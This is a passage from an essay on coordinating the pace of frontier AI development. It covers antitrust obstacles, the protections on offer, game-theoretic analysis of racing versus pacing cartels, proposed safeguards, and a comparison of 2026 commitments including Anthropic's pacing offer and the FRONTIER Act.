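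Existing law is probably sufficient for much joint testing and incident reporting. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, says there are several existing routes and more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. There is also a good case for clearer protection, because the outgoing Biden administration withdrew the general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and its successor had not replaced them by July 2026, according to aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel*.

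The forms of protection on offer differ in strength:

- **Guidance** tells companies what the agencies intend to challenge. The Justice Department can also review a specific plan in advance. Neither stops customers or state governments from suing.
- **A safe harbour** protects companies that meet set conditions. One proposal for joint research, from the International Center for Law & Economics, would use a market share of 25 percent as its threshold. A pact among the leading developers would almost certainly exceed that.
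- **An exemption** removes antitrust liability for the conduct it covers.
- **A legal duty to pace** makes an agreement unnecessary. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring, but also the least likely in the near term.

Amodei prefers regulation too, because it would cover companies that don't want to cooperate. But laws take time, so he thinks companies should develop voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

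Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026. In late November, lawmakers still hoped to pass the bill by the end of the year, and no exemption appears to have become law by early December. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November, antitrust experts were still asking for guidance, and most opposed a formal exemption. One warned that industries have often used safety to justify standards that restrict competition.

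### The objection that pacing protects incumbents

Some critics object to the slowdown itself. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that Amodei's plan would raise rivals' costs. Anthropic accepts embedded evaluators and asks governments to require them everywhere, which the article says would give it an advantage once its rivals bear the same burden. The article recalls the economist Bruce Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists", who both supported bans on selling alcohol, one group for profit and the other on principle, and says that in this case they are the same person.

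The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* similarly argues that newcomers may not be able to afford heavy regulation. It also questions the evaluators' independence, reporting that Anthropic will pay Accenture $1 billion over five years. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Lawmakers and smaller technology companies have asked whether a waiver would strengthen the largest companies, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

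Compliance costs could put newcomers at a disadvantage even if nobody intends it. If audits cost every company 5, a developer that earns 70 loses about 7 percent of its income, but a newcomer that earns 10 loses half. Scaling the requirements to the danger of a company's models would help, although a small company can also build a dangerous model.

The danger may still be real, and a company can profit from a rule that the public needs. But a regulator can test what the leaders want by offering them a version of the rule that doesn't protect them from competition. In the first example, A and B each gain 21 when all three developers pace, and another 35 if C has to close. If they refuse to pace unless C closes, the safety benefit is not their main reason for agreeing.

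### Why good enforcement also helps a cartel

The deeper problem is that penalties work just as well when there is no danger. Suppose racing costs each of the three developers 20 in extra research, both in the original example, where each racer adds 10 percentage points to the chance of disaster, and in a second example, where racing is harmless.

| What each developer gets | Racing is dangerous | Racing is harmless |
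|---|---|---|
| All three race | 29 | 50 |
| All three pace | 70 | 70 |
| It races and the others pace | 93.4 | 106 |

In both cases, the developers would rather all pace, but each would gain by racing alone. An outside adjudicator that fined each racer 44 would keep single developers and pairs from defecting from either agreement. If racing is harmless, however, the agreement only saves the developers money on research while their customers wait for better products.

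Whether the agreement benefits the public depends on how much racing raises the chance of disaster. If pacing costs customers 40 and a disaster would cost the public 300, pacing benefits the public only if racing raises that chance by more than about 13 percentage points. The developers know more about this risk than a court does. A developer that wants to release a model may understate the risk, but developers that want permission for a cartel have a reason to exaggerate it together.

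One remedy is to make pacing too expensive to be worthwhile for a cartel. Suppose each member has to spend 25 on safety research. If racing is harmless, pacing then brings each developer 45 and racing brings 50, so they would rather race. If racing is dangerous, it brings only 29, so they would rather pace. Any spending requirement between 20 and 41 would lead developers to pace only when racing is dangerous. With a requirement of 25, the fine for breaking the agreement would have to exceed 48.4, since a developer that broke it would also save the research money. Auditors would also have to stop companies from relabelling ordinary research as safety research.

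Competition law deliberately makes cartels fragile. Courts won't enforce their contracts, and the leniency policy described earlier rewards the first member to confess. A pacing agreement that might be illegal has the same weaknesses. Its members could not rely on a court to collect a fine, and one of them might report the others to escape prosecution. A designer therefore needs to settle the agreement's legal status before relying on its penalties.

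### What safeguards can do

Publishing an agreement's terms lets customers and courts check what the companies have agreed to. It doesn't rule out a secret deal on prices, and publishing detailed figures about each company's plans would help members of a cartel monitor one another. The parties could publish the limit and the evidence for it, but give each company's figures only to the adjudicator.

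**An expiry date** makes the parties show again that the danger justifies the limit, but it also weakens penalties that come later. In the earlier repeated game, the one-period penalty fails to deter even a developer that values future payoffs as much as present ones if the agreement has less than about a 94 percent chance of still being in force in the next period. A deposit that members get back only after a final inspection would still deter defection.

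**Open membership** makes it harder for the leading developers to shut out rivals. Members could still agree to restrict output, though, and if every producer joined, customers would have no other supplier. Outsiders may also want a say in the terms before they join. China Daily, a state newspaper, described the September proposals as a club that had drafted its rules before announcing the guest list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

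A regulator that attends the companies' meetings can keep the discussion away from prices and customers. Its presence alone does not make the agreement legal, and the regulator may come to favor the companies. A stronger arrangement would have the regulator hear each developer's evidence separately and then set a limit under powers granted by law. The companies would then have no agreement with one another to defend, although courts or legislators would still need to review the regulator's decisions.

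### The commitments of 2026

According to Felstead, Anthropic said in June that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. It added that a credible pause must specify what starts it, what ends it and who decides.

The main federal bill on AI safety is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. It would require developers of frontier models to write plans for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside verification (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The bill grew out of a June draft that also proposed audits twice a year and fines of up to $1 million a day (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

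| | July statement | Anthropic's offer | Amodei's three steps and the replies | White House accord | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Promise or duty** | None; employees ask for government help to slow automated AI development | Slow or pause if others verifiably do | Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI; a 14-day wait at Anthropic | Internal controls, audits and board reviews | Risk plans, incident reports and outside verification |
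| **Disagreement point** | The current race | The current race | A race with evaluators at Anthropic, which committed alone | Each company's own safety practices | State laws and voluntary promises |
| **Private information it brings out** | Employees' views of the danger | Anthropic's willingness to slow | What evaluators learn about internal models and training | Weak controls, if auditors find them | Incidents and plans for severe risks |
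| **Who could break it** | Nobody, since it creates no duties | Any frontier developer that keeps racing | A company and its evaluator | The signers together, by reading it loosely | A developer and its verifier |
| **Outsiders** | The companies themselves | Every developer that has not made the same offer | Developers that have promised nothing | Smaller US developers and foreign ones | Smaller developers and those beyond the reach of US law |
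| **How a breach is seen and punished** | No breach is possible | No verification system yet; others would keep racing | Evaluators' reports; lost reputation | Audits; no penalty | Verifiers and incident reports; daily fines in the June draft |

None of these binds rivals to a common pace. The July statement is still useful evidence about risk, because employees who own shares could lose money from a slowdown, which makes their warning more convincing than one from somebody who would profit. However, the statement contains no figures that a regulator could check.

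Anthropic's offer suits a stag hunt, but the company said only what it expected to do, and did not say who would decide when a pause begins and ends. If every developer waited for proof that the others had slowed, none would slow down, so they would need to start on the same date under the same checks. In November, Amodei wrote that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", so the offer now seems more realistic as a slowdown than as a full stop.

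Embedded evaluation has gone furthest of the three steps. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that Anthropic and OpenAI have both let evaluators in, but neither has fully delivered the promised employee-like access. The second step, coordination among companies in democracies, raises antitrust problems. Holland & Knight suggests that this coordination could include capability checkpoints, such as a rule that a model able to exploit software vulnerabilities at a certain rate must pass specified safety tests before further development.

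The third step, coordination with governments such as China's, depends on what each side can verify. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares such coordination to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. That treaty allowed underground tests because other countries could not reliably detect them from a distance. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its own successor looks much like one where it is answering customers' questions. A treaty on the pace of AI would therefore need inspectors inside data centres, or would have to limit something easier to count.

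Anthropic has taken two further steps alone, which avoids the antitrust problem. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the wait inadequate. Over six generations of models, it would add only 84 days. But a longer wait by one company would leave it further behind its rivals, so the short wait may reflect competition more than Anthropic's view of the danger.

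The White House accord has the widest membership of the voluntary commitments, and its promises restrict the companies little compared with a limit on development speed. The companies therefore have little to gain by leaving, so the accord's survival would not be evidence that they could keep to a speed limit. The accord could still help to build an agreement on speed if the auditors it introduces later gain the power to check compliance.

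The FRONTIER Act would apply to developers that refuse to volunteer, but it too would leave each one free to choose how fast it develops AI. The fines in the June draft might also be too small to deter violations. A company fined $1 million a day for a year would owe $365 million, or 1 percent of its revenue if it earned $36.5 billion that year. It might accept that cost if breaking the rules gave it a lead over its competitors.

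The bill's original version would have blocked, for three years, state laws on how developers build models. This would have worked like a transfer to companies that dislike those laws, giving them a reason to support the bill. According to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, Trahan published a revised outline on 19 November that generally lets states enforce rules at least as protective as the federal ones. The revision protects the public better if federal enforcement is weak, and it is closer to what Amodei wants. But it takes away part of what the companies would have gained from the bill, so some may now prefer no federal law.
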